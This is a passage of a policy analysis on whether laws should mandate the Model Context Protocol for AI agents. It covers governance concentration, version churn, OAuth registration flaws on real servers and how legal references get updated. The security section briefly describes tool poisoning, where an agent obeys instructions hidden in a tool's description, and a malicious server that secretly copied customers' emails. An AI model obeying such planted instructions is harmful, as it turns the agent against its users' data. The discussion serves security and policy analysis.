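The US government was slow to respond both times the market moved, which supports the premise that the law will not change in time. Neither rule made moving much more expensive. A rule about AI agents could add even less to the cost of moving if operators could run two protocols cheaply, and software is usually easier to duplicate than a cable. It could add more if it applied to every operator and forbade alternatives.

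### Whether markets lock people in anyway

Users can stay on an old protocol even when no law requires it. IPv6, the newer internet addressing protocol, became a standard in 1998, but only about half of internet users have it. It does not work directly with the older version, so early adopters had to pay extra for little immediate benefit. A law requiring the old version probably would not have slowed the change much more.

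MCP may be approaching the same position. Developers who dislike it could copy its code and develop their own version. But Bucknall and colleagues think direct competition is probably infeasible, because MCP has too many users and the companies that might fund an alternative already support MCP. If they are right, naming MCP in a law would add little to the lock-in the market has already produced.

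The car chargers give some reason for doubt. CCS looked just as settled in February 2023, and it lost its position in months because a few large companies switched. They correspond to the 60 businesses that moved together in the numerical example. A small group of companies also leads the market for AI agents, and they could abandon MCP together if something better appeared. A law that required MCP would make such a move much harder, even if they all agreed on it. The law would do the most damage when the market looks locked in but isn't.

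A neutral law can also protect an incumbent. Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, a large marketplace could meet its duties with its own private interface. Every shopping agent developer would then have to support that interface separately, which is easier for a large AI company than for a start-up. Similarly, if Congress had subsidised car chargers without a condition on the plug, public money could have paid for stations that only Tesla drivers could use.

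Naming an open protocol can prevent lock-in to a company's private interface. Europe did this with GSM for mobile phones, and the UK did it by requiring its largest banks to share customer data through common interfaces. The case for naming a protocol is strongest where a dominant company, such as a marketplace, might profit from keeping its interface private. It is weaker for connections between agents and tools, because the leading protocol there is already open and free to use.

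Legislators can often get the same protection by requiring that a protocol be open instead of naming one. Congress made a non-proprietary connector a condition of the subsidy, and Tesla opened its design while the agency was writing the rule. The condition would have given Tesla a reason to do so, though the timing does not prove that the subsidy persuaded it. A clause requiring large marketplaces to accept agents through "a published protocol that anyone may implement without a fee" would allow MCP now and a successor later. Marketplaces could still choose different protocols, so developers might have to support several.

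### Who would gain power if a law named MCP

A protocol can be free for everyone to use while a few people decide what goes into it. A law requiring the protocol would give those people much more influence.

Two groups control MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project, has eight "platinum" members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its charter caps their number at eight, and these companies have filled every place since the foundation launched in December 2025. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Companies in the next tier, "gold", share one board seat, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto charter changes, an increase in the cap or the admission of new projects.

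Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, hold "ultimate authority" over the MCP project, and six core maintainers below them decide technical questions. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to how the project is run. Bucknall and colleagues found that all of these maintainers worked for the eight platinum companies, and that the wider community had no procedure for removing them.

The IETF works differently, as the table shows.

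| | MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who chooses the leaders | Platinum members appoint almost all of the foundation's leaders; MCP's leaders join by invitation | A committee of ten contributors, drawn at random |
| How long they serve | MCP's lead maintainers serve for life | Mostly two years |
| How others can remove them | No procedure | Twenty eligible participants can start a recall, which needs a three-quarters majority |

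The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Companies pay engineers to take part, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its drafts from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say its confrontational style discourages non-profit groups. But an IETF leader can lose the post by losing the participants' confidence, while an MCP lead maintainer cannot.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that lead maintainers could steer MCP towards their own employers' products or block features that would help competitors, though they do not claim that anyone has abused these powers. The restaurant's agent might come from a small developer who wants MCP to carry spending limits in a form that any payment company can read. If the lead maintainers refused, the developer could build a modified version and try to persuade others to adopt it. This would be unlikely to succeed,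 but a law that required MCP would make it impossible.

The maintainers' power would depend on how the law referred to MCP. If later versions counted automatically, two people could change the legal duties of every operator in the country by publishing a new one. If the law fixed one version, the maintainers would not have this power, but operators would have to keep using that version until the government amended the law. A legislature that names MCP can therefore reduce lock-in only by giving the maintainers more control, unless it has some other way to review new versions quickly.

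Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that concentrated control speeds up repairs, because a small group with a shared view can add an urgent fix to the protocol faster than a large committee can. The history of OSI partly supports this, since negotiation among national delegations made its standards late and complicated. Bucknall and colleagues call it plausible that concentrated power helps MCP's security. They also consider the argument that MCP needs stable leadership while it grows quickly and can loosen control later, but they point out that of these arrangements, only the three-year veto has an end date.

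The argument about speed is plausible, but it doesn't justify all of the current rules. The IETF was open to anyone and its protocols still beat OSI's, so a project can move quickly without leaders who serve for life. Central control also speeds up only the fixes that the leaders want. After a security company reported a weakness, for example, Anthropic declined in April 2026 to treat it as a flaw in MCP. And a quick decision doesn't make thousands of independent developers install the result, as the slow spread of IPv6 shows.

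A project can have strong leaders and still hold them accountable. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, also has a lead maintainer with wide authority, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could adopt the same rule without slowing its technical work. Only MCP's two lead maintainers can currently propose the change, and a government considering whether to name MCP would be well placed to ask them for it.

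## Security flaws in fast-moving agent protocols

A statute that required one version of MCP would also require operators to keep that version's weaknesses. The harm would depend on how often the maintainers replace a version and whether the important flaws are in the protocol's text.

### Five versions in less than two years

The MCP project has published five versions since November 2024, about 158 days apart on average. Each version after the first changed the authorisation rules.

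| Version | Days since the last one | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | – | No framework |
| 2025-03-26 | 141 | Optional OAuth, with automatic registration of new programs recommended |
| 2025-06-18 | 84 | Servers must check that a token was meant for them |
| 2025-11-25 | 160 | A different registration method recommended, with the old one as a fallback |
| 2026-07-28 | 245 | The old registration method deprecated but still working |

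The Model Context Protocol project identifies each version of its specification by a date, which changes only when the maintainers make a change that breaks compatibility. They add smaller improvements to the current version but stop editing it once a newer one replaces it. A law that required an old version would therefore tie operators to a specification that the maintainers no longer correct, although developers could still fix bugs in the software that implements it.

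MCP's release pace should become steadier, because its maintainers now plan to release a version every March and September (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). New features must be ready two and a half months before each release, and in the last month only fixes for critical security flaws and serious defects can change the text. Regulators could plan around that timetable, but a version named in a law would still be current for only about six months.

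### How MCP changed its authorisation method

Anthropic designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly for servers on the user's own computer, where a login matters less. Servers on the internet must verify who is calling, and the March 2025 version added a framework for this, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2025).

The framework uses OAuth, in which a service needs to identify the program asking for access and where to send the reply once the user approves. Developers traditionally register their program with each service by hand. An agent may connect to thousands of servers its developer has never heard of, so the March 2025 version recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a program register itself on first contact. The restaurant's agent could then connect to a new saffron supplier's server without anyone filling in a form.

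This method is vulnerable because the server takes the program's name and return address from the program itself, and an impostor can supply both. Bucknall and colleagues report that the method placed too much of the burden on server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly.

In November 2025 the maintainers recommended Client ID Metadata Documents instead. An agent's developer publishes a file listing the agent's name and return addresses at a web address the developer controls. The server fetches the file and, under the current rules from Model Context Protocol (2026), must check the return address in each request against it. A fraudster can still publish a file on their own domain, but cannot easily pass off an agent as coming from somebody else's domain.

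The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal behind the change kept the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, but moved it from "should" to "may". In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated it, which means they intend to remove it. A deprecated feature normally stays for at least twelve months, or ninety days in urgent cases. Unless the maintainers use the urgent route, the earliest scheduled release that could drop the method is in September 2027, two and a half years after MCP first recommended it. They kept it so that existing software would go on working, and no law required them to.

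The Model Context Protocol project's roadmap includes a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a secret key held by the agent's software, so that a copied token is useless on its own. A law that locked in the July 2026 version of the protocol would leave this method out.

### Registration flaws on real servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) examined how developers had applied these rules. The researchers used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, then sent each one MCP's opening message. Of the 7,973 that gave a valid reply, about 41% offered their tools to anyone without a login, 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30% (2,428 servers) used OAuth. Most of the unprotected servers they looked at were tests or demonstrations,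 but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

The detailed tests needed servers that let a program register automatically through Dynamic Client Registration, which 1,118 of the OAuth servers advertised. The researchers removed duplicates, servers they could not connect to and servers behind strict company access controls, which left 119. They connected to these with an ordinary coding assistant, recorded the messages, and altered some to see whether the servers would reject them. Their software raised 379 alerts, of which they confirmed 325 by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data.

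All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in registration. Nearly all of these 115 let anyone anonymously register any return address, so the code that proves a user's approval could be sent to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues reported the problems to the companies affected. Nine vulnerabilities now have entries in the public catalogue that security teams use, seven of them for registration flaws.

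The 96.6% figure covers only 119 servers, which the researchers chose because they offered Dynamic Client Registration. The 115 flawed servers make up less than 5% of the 2,428 that used OAuth, and the rate among servers outside the sample is unknown. The servers with strict access controls, which the researchers could not test, were probably better defended. OAuth mistakes also occur outside MCP. An earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

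Zhou and colleagues classify the problems they found as implementation flaws, but the protocol's text seems partly responsible. The March 2025 authorisation rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required servers to validate return addresses. Twenty-eight of the tested servers broke this rule by accepting an address that differed from the registered one. A server that let a stranger register a new address arguably did not break it, because the address then matched the registration. The rules allowed any address that used HTTPS. Zhou and colleagues want the maintainers to make limits on return addresses compulsory, which would correct the text as well as the software.

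### The dispute over how local servers start

Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, and the agent's software starts them by running a command stored in its settings. In April 2026 the company OX Security disclosed that the official SDKs pass this command to the operating system without checking it. Someone who could change the settings could make the computer run a program of their choice. Bucknall and colleagues point out that every server built on those SDKs inherits this behaviour.

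Anthropic answered that this is not a vulnerability in MCP. It said the protocol assumes that a user's settings are trustworthy, and that the developer of the host application, such as a coding assistant, is responsible for protecting those settings. An update to MCP's security policy later clarified this position.

One proposal would have let agent software launch only verified servers with a published manifest, a file that describes the server. This would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish manifests, and developers of agent software would have had to enforce them, and this work would have grown with the number of servers.

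Anthropic's position is reasonable for a programmer who writes the settings personally. It is weaker for the restaurant's owner, who would probably accept whatever settings came with a stock-control tool and cannot judge them. A law that named one version of MCP would still let application developers add safeguards. But it could prevent the stronger repair, because a change that broke existing servers would need a new version date. A regulator who relied on MCP alone would also adopt the maintainers' view of who is responsible, unless the law assigned responsibility itself.

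### Flaws in the text, the software and the model

A law that names a protocol version affects some security flaws much more than others. The table compares requiring a version with dropping it from the law.

| Where the flaw is | Example | If the law requires the version | If the law drops the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol's text | The first version has no authorisation framework | Operators have to keep using the flawed text | Operators can move to a text that corrects it |
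| Implementation | A server accepts a return address other than the registered one | Developers can fix it without changing version | It helps only if newer software has safer defaults |
| AI model | An agent obeys instructions hidden in a tool's description | No effect on the flaw | No effect on the flaw |

Naming a protocol version in law can even help with implementation flaws, because an inspector who finds that a server skips a compulsory check can cite the specific requirement it violates. This is harder under a general duty to be secure.

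Flaws in the model need different remedies. An AI model reads a tool's description as ordinary text, so a dishonest author can hide instructions in it, an attack called tool poisoning. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to phishing, which exploits a person rather than the email system. They add that human gullibility is fairly stable while AI models change every few months, so an agent's resistance could improve or worsen without any change to the protocol. Better models and limits on what an agent can do without asking may help.

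A malicious server can also follow the protocol fully. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying customers' emails to an outsider. Requiring or dropping a version of MCP would not have stopped it.

Newer versions can also introduce flaws. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis of the July 2026 version that Akamai, a security and cloud company, published a month before the version's release. Akamai found that the version removed some older risks, including prompts that a server could start without being asked. But it also repeats some details of a request in a second place, so a security filter might check one copy while the server acts on the other. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted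 prompt into a stolen credential* that the July version makes developers, rather than the protocol, responsible for enforcing security. A law that automatically adopted each new version would bring operators these risks along with the fixes.

Another protocol would not obviously be safer. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether A2A has the same kinds of flaw, and researchers have studied MCP more closely because more people use it. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five agent protocols on functions such as membership, voting and audit, and finds that neither MCP nor A2A defines a tamper-evident log. An optional A2A extension adds identifiers that help people trace messages across systems, but it does not reveal whether someone has altered the record. A lawmaker who wanted reliable records would have to require them separately, whichever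 protocol the law named.

### If a statute had required the March 2025 version

If a legislature had required operators in June 2025 to connect their agents to tools through MCP version 2025-03-26, the statute would have been out of date within weeks at most, because the maintainers published a newer version on 18 June. By December 2026 the statute would have been three versions behind.

The statute would not have required a login, because authorisation was optional in the March 2025 version and in the next one. The 41% of servers that Zhou and colleagues found without a login could have complied without changes, unless a separate clause required authorisation.

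A law that named the March 2025 version would have had an unclear effect on registration. Engineers use "must" for a requirement, "should" for a strong recommendation and "may" for an option. The March version said that servers "should" support Dynamic Client Registration and that those without it had to offer another way to register. An operator could have argued that the safer method introduced in November was such an alternative. But a cautious company would probably have kept the recommended method, since a court might have treated a departure from it as a breach. A legislature that cites a technical document has to state whether its recommendations are binding.

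Some later protections would have been possible under the March version but harder to use. The June 2025 version required servers to reject tokens issued for a different server, a check the March version did not forbid. But the check works only if the agent's software requests a token for a particular server, and software built only to the March version does not have to do that.

The July 2026 version would have caused a direct conflict because it drops the opening exchange of messages that the March 2025 version relies on. An operator who wanted to use it would have had to support both versions. MCP allows a server to do this, so the extra work might be modest, but the old version would remain available to attackers as well as customers. Bucknall and colleagues note that supporting old versions can create openings for attack.

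Much of this might have happened without the statute. No law required developers to use Dynamic Client Registration, yet Zhou and colleagues found 1,118 servers still advertising it in a study published six months after MCP stopped recommending it. The statute would have done the most harm to careful operators who wanted to stop using the old method. The harm would grow once the maintainers removed that method, because operators under the statute would then depend on software that others no longer supported.

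A duty to use MCP in any version would have avoided this problem, but an operator could then have complied by using the November 2024 version, which had no authorisation framework. A law that names a protocol without specifying a version needs at least a minimum version or a separate security duty.

### HTTPS and DNSSEC

Leaving security optional also has drawbacks, as it did on the web. Engineers standardised HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, in 1996 without encryption. They standardised HTTPS, the encrypted form, in 2000, but for years mainly payment sites used it, because the card industry required it. Half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017.

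Bucknall and colleagues credit the later spread of HTTPS to three changes. The service Let's Encrypt made HTTPS certificates easier and cheaper to get, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. The federal rule covered a small part of the web, so it cannot explain the whole change, and nobody can cleanly separate its effect from those of the other two.

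DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, adds digital signatures to the directory that translates website names into network addresses, so that a computer can detect a forged entry. In 2008, several years before its HTTPS rule, the White House told federal agencies to adopt DNSSEC, but most of the internet did not follow. Adoption remains in single-digit percentages, partly because each organisation gains little until others adopt it too. Browsers also did not warn people about sites that lacked it. The comparison with HTTPS suggests that a mandate works best when the secure option is also cheap and users can see when it is missing.

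HTTPS was also a better thing for a rule to require than a dated version of MCP would be. It had been a standard for about 15 years, and the rule did not tie agencies to one version of TLS, the encryption protocol it uses. When TLS 1.3 appeared in 2018, federal sites could adopt it without a change in the rule.

A comparable rule for agents might forbid servers that act on a user's account from accepting requests without a login. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that agencies or large companies could require verified or certified servers, much as the government required HTTPS on its own sites. They warn that such measures work only after the protocol defines the secure method, which MCP does not yet do for many security features.

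### ADS-B in aviation

Aviation provides an example of a law that made a protocol compulsory before it was secure. An aircraft using Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) works out its position, usually from satellite signals, and broadcasts it with its identity to air traffic controllers and nearby aircraft. In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration ruled that aircraft would need ADS-B equipment to fly in most controlled airspace from 1 January 2020, and it named the technical standards the equipment had to meet.

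ADS-B messages carry no authentication, so a receiver cannot tell from the message alone whether it came from the aircraft it names. Researchers publicized this in 2012, but the transition to ADS-B continued with the same message format. The format is hard to fix because the most common kind of message is only 112 bits long, which leaves little room for a digital signature, and because any replacement would have to work for aircraft and ground stations in many countries.

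This weakness predates the rule, because engineers had settled the format earlier. The rule also gave controllers more frequent and precise positions than radar does. The agency kept part of its radar network as a backup, so controllers can compare a broadcast with an independent measurement. Requiring ADS-B was probably still the right decision, but it meant that every aircraft in that airspace had to use a format with this weakness.

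Agent software is much easier to replace than aircraft equipment, so operators could fix a flaw in a mandated version of MCP sooner, but only if the law let them leave that version. Air traffic controllers had radar to fall back on, whereas a saffron supplier who receives an order placed with a stolen token may be able to check it only by phoning the restaurant.

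## How quickly a legal reference to a protocol can be updated

The lock-in argument holds only if the law does not change in time, as was the case with the American rules on OSI and car chargers. Other laws that cite a technical document have switched to a new edition within months. The speed depends largely on how the law refers to the document and which procedure an amendment has to follow.

### Static and dynamic references

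A law can make an outside document binding by citing it, which is called incorporation by reference. American agencies do this by identifying the document in a rule without reprinting it (Bremer, 2022). A static reference fixes one edition, so "MCP version 2025-03-26" would mean that text until the rule was amended. A dynamic reference, such as "the current version of MCP", includes later editions automatically.

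American federal agencies may use only static references. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) limits approval to a single edition, and "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included". The wording was the same in January 2025. An agency must state the document's title, date, edition and publisher, file a copy with the Office of the Federal Register, and ask for approval at least 20 working days before it submits the final rule. To move to a newer edition, it must publish a notice and amend its rule.

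Bremer (2013) defends this ban on dynamic references. People need to know which text binds them on a given day. The agency should also judge each edition for itself, since a later edition may not be as good as the first. Automatic updating also denies the public a chance to comment on changes. The constitutional objection is that a dynamic reference gives the agency's power to a private body. With MCP, that power would go to the project's two lead maintainers.

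The ban applies to agencies but not to Congress. Federal drug law defines an adulterated medicine partly by the standards in the United States Pharmacopeia, which a private organisation keeps revising. That arrangement has lasted for more than a century, although some lawyers still argue that it is unconstitutional. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. A statute that let MCP's maintainers change operators' duties, with no public body able to reject the changes, would be much easier to challenge.

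Agencies must also show that the people affected can obtain the document. This can be awkward with industrial standards, because many publishers depend on selling them. Bremer reports that ASTM International, which writes the American toy safety standard, earned about $35 million of its $54 million in revenue from publications in 2010. MCP's text is free online, so an agency that cited it would not have this problem.

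### Harmonised standards in the European courts

The EU usually cites outside documents through harmonised standards, which give those who follow them a presumption of conformity. The legal status of these standards was unclear until *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), in which an Irish builder blamed cracks in a Dublin youth centre on a supplier's stone. The companies disputed whether the stone met a national standard based on a harmonised one. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the harmonised standard was part of EU law, so the court could interpret it. According to EU Law Radar, the court left it to national law to decide whether the standard was an implied term of the contract.

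The *James Elliott* court relied on the Commission's control of the process. The Commission asks for a harmonised standard, supervises the work and publishes the reference that gives the standard its effect. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the judgment applies. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that it concerns only the Court's own power to answer questions from national courts.

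A judgment of 5 March 2024 made that narrow reading harder to defend. The Commission had refused to give two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of four harmonised standards. The Court annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure. In *Is it really all about the money?*, Kanevskaia takes the ruling to mean that such standards should be free of charge because they are part of EU law. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are more cautious in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), whose title gives their main point.

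Free access would be no obstacle for MCP in Europe either, but its origin would be. Only three recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and the telecoms body ETSI) can issue a harmonised standard, so one of them would first have to adopt MCP as its own. The Commission could then refuse to publish the reference to any edition it objected to. It could not block a new version in this way if a law simply required "the current version of MCP". The EU courts have also limited the transfer of discretionary power to outside bodies since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958.

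### How long American rules take

Before an American agency can publish a significant rule, the White House Office of Management and Budget reviews it twice, once as a proposal and once in its final form. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) puts the limit at 90 days for each review, with a public comment period of 30 to 60 days in between, or up to 180 days for a complex rule. In practice a review takes roughly two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Two such reviews and a 60-day comment period take about seven months, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments.

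Estimates of how long the whole rulemaking process takes vary widely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, closely examined 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly 14, though GAO warned that the agencies had kept little data. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that workplace rules took more than seven years on average between 1981 and 2010.

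Other researchers found much shorter times. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) reports that Yackee and Yackee found a median of 12 months and a mean of 18 from an agency's announcement of a draft rule to the final rule. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* reports a median of 401 days from the first notice in the government's agenda of planned rules.

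The table shows how many MCP versions would come out in each of these times, first at the average interval between versions so far (158 days) and then at the planned pace of two versions a year.

| Source | Time for one rule | MCP versions at the past pace | MCP versions at the planned pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Regulatory Review (median) | 12 months | 2.3 | 2 |
| Cato Institute (median) | 401 days | 2.5 | 2.2 |
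| GAO, 16 rules (average) | About 4 years | 9 | 8 |
| GAO, workplace safety (average) | More than 7 years | 16 or more | 14 or more |

The shorter times are a better guide to how long it takes to replace one version of a protocol with another. The 16 rules GAO studied were all major, and changing a version number needs less analysis than writing a new safety rule. But the medians cover only rules that agencies finished, so they leave out cases such as the car-charger connector rule, which still hasn't been amended.

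Even an amendment that took only 12 months would be too slow if it named a single version. An agency that began updating its rule on 28 July 2026 to cite the version of MCP released that day would finish in late July 2027. By then, the version planned for March would be four months old and the next one about two months away, so the new rule would cite an outdated text from the first day.

### Shortcuts for small changes

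A direct final rule saves time on changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The agency publishes the final text straight away, and the rule takes effect on a set date unless someone sends an adverse comment. In the Federal Aviation Administration's version, as Bremer describes it, people generally have 60 days to comment, and the agency confirms the date within 15 days after that. The pipeline safety agency lists adopting new editions of industry standards as a proper use of the procedure.

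One serious objection can stop a direct final rule. This makes the method less dependable for agent protocols, because a company that sells a rival to MCP, or has not yet updated its own software, would have a reason to object. The method may also be unavailable to agencies whose statutes require extra steps. The FTC, for instance, normally has to offer an informal hearing when it writes rules on unfair or deceptive practices, unless Congress tells it to use the ordinary procedure.

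In an emergency, an agency can skip the comment period if it has good cause. It might well have good cause if criminals were exploiting a version of MCP. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the 116 major interim final rules it reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025. Interim final rules take effect first and invite comments afterwards. However, Mills's *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (2019) found that although agencies finished rules sooner when they involved a wider range of staff, courts overturned the faster rules more often.

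Congress included a quicker update process in its 2008 law on toys. When ASTM, a private standards body, revises its toy standard, it notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The new edition becomes compulsory after 180 days unless the commission decides within the first 90 that the revision does not improve safety. ASTM gave notice of its 2023 edition that October, and toymakers had to comply from 20 April 2024. The commission's power to reject a revision answers much of the objection that such laws let private bodies make law.

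A new version of MCP comes out about every 180 days, so operators would always be moving to one version while the maintainers released the next. That would be tolerable if the law let operators adopt the newer version early. Bremer also found that the toy law requires ASTM to announce a revision but not to explain what changed, a weakness because the agency then has to work out the changes itself. Some agencies get better results when whoever wants the update files a petition setting out the differences.

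Agencies can also relax an outdated reference without amending it. The Coast Guard, which approves marine equipment before sale, can accept a design built to a newer standard if the manufacturer proves it is at least as effective as one built to the old standard. Workplace inspectors treat using a newer edition of a standard as a minor breach without a penalty, though the employer still has a violation on record. A rule on agents could take the Coast Guard's approach. An operator who moved to a safer version of MCP would then only have to show that no important protection had become weaker.

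### USB-C and the EU's delegated acts

The EU's common-charger directive names a technology and provides a way to update the reference. According to the European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026), the directive requires phones and many other devices to have a USB-C charging socket, and those that need more than 15 watts must support the USB Power Delivery protocol. The annex cites dated editions of the technical standards. The Commission can change these citations by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

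The Directive of November 2022 cited editions from 2021. On 27 June 2023 the European Commission adopted a regulation replacing them with the 2022 editions. According to the Spanish text, *Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2023/1717* (European Commission, 2023), the regulation was published on 11 September, about ten months after the Directive, and entered into force 20 days later. Phones did not have to comply until December 2024, so no manufacturer had to build to the 2021 editions.

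Another delegated act took about as long to go from adoption to publication. According to CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026), it was adopted on 16 February 2026 and published on 29 April, 72 days later, compared with 76 days for the charger act. Two cases are too few for a reliable average, and neither figure includes the drafting. The implementing acts on digital identity wallets went from published draft to adoption in under four months in 2024.

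An EU directive also needs national laws to carry it out. Some governments asked whether they would have to amend theirs each time the charger annex changed, and the European Commission said they would. Germany avoided this by referring to the annex in its law, so each change applies there automatically. Although this is a dynamic reference, the objection about private lawmakers does not apply, because EU institutions control the annex. An EU rule on agents could avoid the need for national amendments if it were a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

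### The health-data rule that lets developers move ahead

The closest American model for a law that names agent protocols is probably the rule on electronic health records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Application Programming Interface Standards* names Release 4.0.1 of FHIR, a standard format for exchanging patient data between programs, and a version of US Core, a guide to using FHIR with American records. MITRE's *ONC Certification Program* lists US Core 3.1.1 as the version in the original rule and 6.1.0 as its replacement from 1 January 2026. Certification under the rule is voluntary, but federal payments to hospitals depend on it, and the vast majority of record systems are certified.

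Developers can use newer versions of a standard without waiting for the rule to change. The health IT office, ONC, describes its yearly process for approving them in the *2026 Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP) Fact Sheet* (2026). ONC asks for public comments, announces the approved versions in June, and lets developers use them about 60 days later. A developer with a certified product must notify its customers and its certifier in advance, then pass tests for the new version. ONC approved US Core 9.0.0 in the month it came out, and developers could use it from 29 August. By contrast, version 6.1.0, released in June 2023, took two and a half years to become the required version.

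By contrast, ONC proposed an ordinary amendment to the same programme in December 2025. According to Health IT Answers' *What's Happening at the ONC* (2026), the industry expected a final rule in late summer or early autumn 2026 at the soonest.

If a regulator handled MCP this way, it could approve a version released in March in June and let operators use it by the end of August. Operators could not use a version released in September until the following August. Two approval rounds a year would remove most of that delay.

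ONC's process has two drawbacks that would matter more for agents. Developers could start using the 2026 versions four months before 31 December, when ONC's official test tools for them were due. ONC also stopped letting earlier approvals lapse each year, so developers can choose among four versions of US Core, and two certified systems may run different ones. Hospitals can manage if their software supports several versions, but the saffron wholesaler might have to support every version a customer's agent is allowed to use.

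The process also cannot remove the version that the rule names. Version 6.1.0 stays lawful until ONC completes a new rule, even if every newer version is better. This does little harm for health records, but an old version of MCP might have a security flaw that newer versions fix.

### The health-claims format from 2006

American health insurance has been much slower to change its formats. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required the health department to adopt standard electronic formats for claims, payments and similar messages. The first set, from August 2000, used version 4010 of a family of business formats called X12. Its replacement, version 5010, became compulsory on 1 January 2012 and is still required for insurance claims. The version 5010 guide to those claims dates from May 2006, so it is more than 20 years old.

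Little of this was due to the rulemaking procedure. The department proposed version 5010 in August 2008 and issued the final rule less than five months later, in January 2009. HIPAA allows changes as often as once a year. But the final rule gave the industry almost three years to prepare, and the department then delayed enforcement by another six months because many organisations were not ready. Doctors, hospitals and insurers all had to change the same messages at about the same time, and each depended on the others.

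MCP software is easier to update than hospital billing systems, so an agency might set a compliance deadline of months instead of years. Still, estimates of how quickly the law can change should include the compliance period as well as the rulemaking times in the table. At two versions a year, MCP would go through six versions in the three years that the health industry needed.

### Germany's algorithm list and the robots.txt commitment

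Germany used to update its technical requirements for electronic signatures every year without amending the law. The federal network regulator published a list of cryptographic algorithms suitable for qualified signatures, based on advice from the federal office for information security. The rules required a review every year, or sooner if necessary. Each algorithm had an expiry date, normally at least six years ahead, so signature providers knew in advance when they would have to switch. The system ended in 2017, when a law built around the EU's eIDAS regulation replaced the German signature act.

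The list could retire methods before they failed. By mid-2008 it no longer accepted the hash function SHA-1 for most new signatures, although researchers did not publicly produce two files with the same SHA-1 hash until 2017. Expiry dates work well for cryptography because experts can estimate how many years an algorithm has left. Nobody can make a similar forecast for an agent protocol, because a flaw may be discovered suddenly. A regulator could at least tie a version's end date to the maintainers' schedule for removing it.

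The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, uses a conditional dynamic reference. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that the programs they use to collect web pages will follow robots.txt, a file listing which pages of a website such programs may visit. The code cites the IETF's 2022 specification of robots.txt and also covers later versions, provided the IETF shows that AI companies and publishers can feasibly implement them. Signatories also agree to respect other widely adopted opt-out methods, and in December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which ones should count.

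This formula avoids the need for an amendment, and the condition offers some protection against an unworkable new version. The formula is easier to accept in a code that companies can decline, as Meta did entirely and xAI did for every chapter except safety. Robots.txt is also small and changes slowly. Website owners had used it for 28 years before the IETF published its specification, whereas MCP changed its authorisation rules four times in its first two years.

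### Who would decide that a version is unsafe

Approving a new version can wait a few months, but a dangerous one often has to be withdrawn sooner. The MCP maintainers would usually learn of a flaw first, and they have an urgent route for removing features. But they may dispute that there is a flaw, as Anthropic did in response to the report on how local servers start. A law that let them alone decide when to withdraw a version would leave the public unprotected in such a dispute.

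The US government already has one fast procedure of this sort. Since 2021 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has kept a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal civilian agencies must fix each new one by a deadline, typically within two or three weeks. This requirement binds only those agencies. A similar power over private operators of AI agents would need a statute and a quick way for companies to challenge a mistaken listing.

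The agencies most likely to be given the job of updating these references have limited capacity for it. NIST has strong expertise in cryptography and identity, and its advice on retiring old algorithms is influential far outside government. But it writes standards and does not police companies. It has also struggled with the related task of maintaining the national database of software vulnerabilities. In February 2024 it cut back the analysis it adds to each entry, and in March 2025 it reported that its backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32% in a year.

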